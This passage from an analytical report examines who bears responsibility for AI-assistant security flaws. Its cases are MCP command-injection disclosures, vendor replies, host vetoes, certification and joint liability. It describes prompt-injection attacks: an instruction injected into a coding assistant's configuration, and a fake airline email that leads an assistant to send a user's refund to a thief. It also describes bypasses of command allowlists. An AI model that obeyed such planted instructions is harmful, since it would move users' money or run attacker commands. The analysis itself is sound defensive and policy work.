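Other suppliers agreed with Anthropic. LangChain told the researchers that an application's author is responsible for checking untrusted input. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists Amazon, NVIDIA and GitHub Copilot among those that rejected its reports. Suppliers gave one of three reasons: their product is supposed to let users run code, they provide only the connection and their customers must secure it, or the code runs in a sandbox. OX Security concedes that a sandbox protects other users' data, but says an attacker could still use the machine for free computing power.

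OX Security's answer was that one change in the official kits would have protected every product built on them. According to flyingpenguin, it proposed four measures:

- Replace free-form commands with a manifest, a fixed description of what to run.
- Allow only listed commands by default.
- Require programmers to set a "dangerous mode" flag before software can build a command from changing input.
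- Make marketplaces for MCP servers verify who wrote each one.

If responsibility falls on whoever had control, the product makers bear the most, because they let outsiders write the command. flyingpenguin sides with OX Security but accepts that some of the exposure came from people putting software meant for local use on the public internet.

Comparing the work required on each side favors OX Security. flyingpenguin counts more than 32,000 code repositories that depend on the MCP software. If each maintainer spent two hours looking for the mistake, that would take 64,000 hours, or about 32 years of full-time work. Changing all ten official kits would take about 5,000 hours, even at 500 hours each. The comparison is rough, since many of those projects never pass outside input to a command, and a new default would break some that do so safely. But the gap is large, and when so many separate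 teams make the same mistake, the design is probably part of the cause.

The "dangerous mode" flag looks like the best of the four proposals because it leaves the function available but makes the programmer take a deliberate step to use it with changing input. A list of allowed commands is weaker. OX Security itself got around such lists in two products, Flowise and Upsonic, through options that the allowed commands accepted. A list in the official kits could fail the same way.

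Both sides are partly right. A product maker shouldn't let strangers supply commands, and the kits' maintainers should make that hard to do by accident. The same division makes sense for cloud defaults. It has little bearing on the responsibility of model developers, because most of these attacks don't involve a model and better training wouldn't stop them. Anthropic was acting as a toolkit author, and it no longer had sole control of the protocol. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic had donated MCP to a Linux Foundation body in December 2025, a month before OX Security contacted the company about the flaw.

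Each side has an interest in the outcome. OX Security sells a product that detects the pattern it reported, and flyingpenguin's author promotes a rival tool. Anthropic avoids work and possible liability if product makers remain responsible for authorization.

A related disagreement concerned coding assistants, where an injected instruction could add a command to the assistant's configuration. Windsurf made the change without asking the user, and its flaw received an official vulnerability number. Claude Code, Cursor and others asked for approval first, and their makers considered that sufficient. In a statement quoted by ITPro, Anthropic said the reported issue wasn't a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". OX Security objected that people can approve the change without knowing what the file contains. Anthropic's own experiment, in which most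 testers let a dangerous command through, supports that objection.

Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with STDIO connections, according to ITPro. By April, the makers of LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT had fixed their own products, The Hacker News reported.

Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the July 28 revision went further in leaving security to those who build on the protocol, by shifting enforcement to developers and the services they run. There is reason to doubt that they are ready. In September, OX Security found security shortcomings after analyzing more than 15,000 MCP servers, according to Muncaster (2026), in *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*. In November, another firm, Alt Security, said it had found dozens of flaws in software built on MCP. Five that it had made public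 now had fixes, but many that it had reported privately did not, according to Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*.

### The account host's veto

The account host can refuse an action whatever the assistant does. If someone breaks into Wrenfield, every check in Wrenfield's code may fail, but the mail provider can still reject a request to send a thousand messages. One rule at the host also covers every assistant that connects to it. A mail provider could withhold password-reset emails from all outside apps, so each operator would not have to remember to filter them out.

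The host doesn't know what the user asked for. A bank can see that a $400 payment is going to a new payee, but not whether the customer wanted to make it. Hosts are therefore better suited to setting general limits than to judging individual tasks.

The objection to relying on hosts is that they can use security as a pretext for excluding rivals. Google hosts Ruth's Gmail account and also offers its own assistant, so it would gain if other assistants worked badly in Gmail. Amazon's attempt to keep Perplexity's shopping assistant out of its store raised the same suspicion.

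In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) treat ownership of the boundary as a problem of bargaining power. They define a delegation right as an account holder's right to have software do what she may already do by hand. She must be able to revoke it, and it doesn't extend her permissions or transfer her account. They ask whether the host, the user or a certification scheme should control its use.

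If the host has a free veto, operators face what economists call hold-up. Suppose Wrenfield could spend $600,000 adapting its assistant to one mail provider and earn $1 million from the result. Once Wrenfield has spent the money, the provider can threaten to cut it off unless it hands over half the earnings. Wrenfield would then lose $100,000 overall, and because it can foresee this, it doesn't build the feature. If the user has an unconditional right instead, the operator can build freely but has too little reason to prevent harm to the host and other people.

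Zhang and Xu favor certification. An assistant that meets published standards for authorization, logging, security and revocation would get protected access, and the host couldn't refuse the assistant merely because it is software. The host could still suspend it for reasons such as a verified privacy breach, but should document those reasons and allow an appeal. In an emergency, the host could act first and face review afterward.

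The host could act as certifier, since it knows its own systems, but it has a conflict of interest. A government agency could do the job instead but may be too slow. Independent auditors under public oversight are a third option, which suits markets where the host competes with the assistants. Certification also costs money, so strict standards could shut out small operators.

The paper's simulations have limited relevance to security. In a model of online shopping, certification raised investment by assistant makers from 47% of the ideal level to 94%. The gain from that investment was worth $3.73 billion a year, compared with $0.05 billion from lower risk. Zhang and Xu chose the inputs for illustration and say the results aren't estimates of any real dispute. Certification in this model mainly reduces hold-up, and its effect on stolen refunds would depend on the certification standards.

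They also expect hosts to need more control where an account contains other people's information, as on a messaging service. The same applies to email, because Ruth can agree to let an assistant read her inbox, but the people who wrote to her haven't agreed to that. A mail provider therefore has a better case for strict limits than a shop does.

Their table of liabilities, shortened here, follows the principle that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk:

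| Party in *Delegation Rights* | Role in Ruth's case | Main responsibilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent provider | Wrenfield, as operator | Actions outside the authorized scope, unsafe automation under its control, missing logs, ignored revocations |
| Host platform | Mail provider | Arbitrary exclusion, favoring its own products in the name of security, careless login or interface security |
| Account holder | Ruth | Knowingly authorizing malicious software, fraudulent instructions, overriding required warnings |
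| Independent certifier | None at present | Grossly negligent or corrupt review, failing to update standards |

Ruth has much less responsibility in this table than under OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer terms. She is responsible only for what she does knowingly, which fits the evidence on how people approve requests.

The table has no row for the model developer, so it can't settle a dispute between Wrenfield and the company that trained its model. It also lists several ways a host can be liable for refusing an assistant and fewer for letting a harmful action through, so a cautious host might refuse too little. The remedy is to protect refusals of particular actions more strongly than bans on particular assistants. For example, a bank that holds every large payment to a new payee, including those its own assistant makes, is probably protecting customers, but it should have to explain why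 if it applies the rule only to other companies' assistants.

### One accountable party and joint liability

Under CoSAI's rule of one accountable party per activity, each company knows what it has to build and test before anything goes wrong. If something does go wrong, joint liability lets the victim collect the full loss from any responsible company, as under the GDPR, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves.

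The rule that insists on a single party is compatible with the rule that allows several, because a single loss can follow the failure of several controls, each with its own owner. The list of owners also makes it easier to divide the cost, because a court can see which company neglected its part.

With only the list, Ruth would have to work out which control had failed from logs she can't see, and she would get nothing if the responsible company had gone bankrupt. Joint liability alone might leave each company waiting for another to write the authorization check.

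Under joint liability, a large developer might have to pay for a bankrupt operator's mistake, and could respond by raising prices or refusing small customers. A fault-based rule limits this risk, because a company that did nothing wrong normally owes nothing. The developer wouldn't be liable merely for supplying the model.

Bankruptcy also weakens Calabresi's test. An operator with $50,000 in assets and a possible loss of $2 million has little reason to care about losses beyond the first $50,000, even if it could prevent the whole loss for less than anyone else. Zhang and Xu suggest that providers of high-risk agents carry insurance or post a bond before certification. That would protect victims without making the developer liable for everyone's losses.

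### One injected refund

Suppose the fake airline notice leads Wrenfield's assistant to send Ruth's $400 to a stranger. An investigation looks at three controls:

| Control | Accountable party | What the investigation finds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparing the destination with Ruth's card | Wrenfield | Nobody wrote it |
| Screening the model's input for attacks | Developer | Its documentation said the screening was on, but an update had switched it off |
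| Checking that mail comes from the domain it names | Mail provider | Worked correctly, because the thief owned a domain that resembled the airline's |

The mail provider owes nothing. Suppose a court assigns 80% of the fault to Wrenfield and 20% to the developer, because Wrenfield's comparison would have stopped the theft even if the screening failed. Under joint liability, Ruth can collect the whole $400 from Wrenfield, which can then recover $80 from the developer.

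If Wrenfield is bankrupt, she can collect the full $400 from the developer, which probably won't recover Wrenfield's $320 share. If each company owed only its own share, she would get $80. In the American states that bar negligence claims for purely financial losses, she might get nothing from the developer under either rule.

If the screening had been on and had missed the email, the developer would have a good argument that it did what it promised. Ruth would then have to wait with Wrenfield's other creditors.
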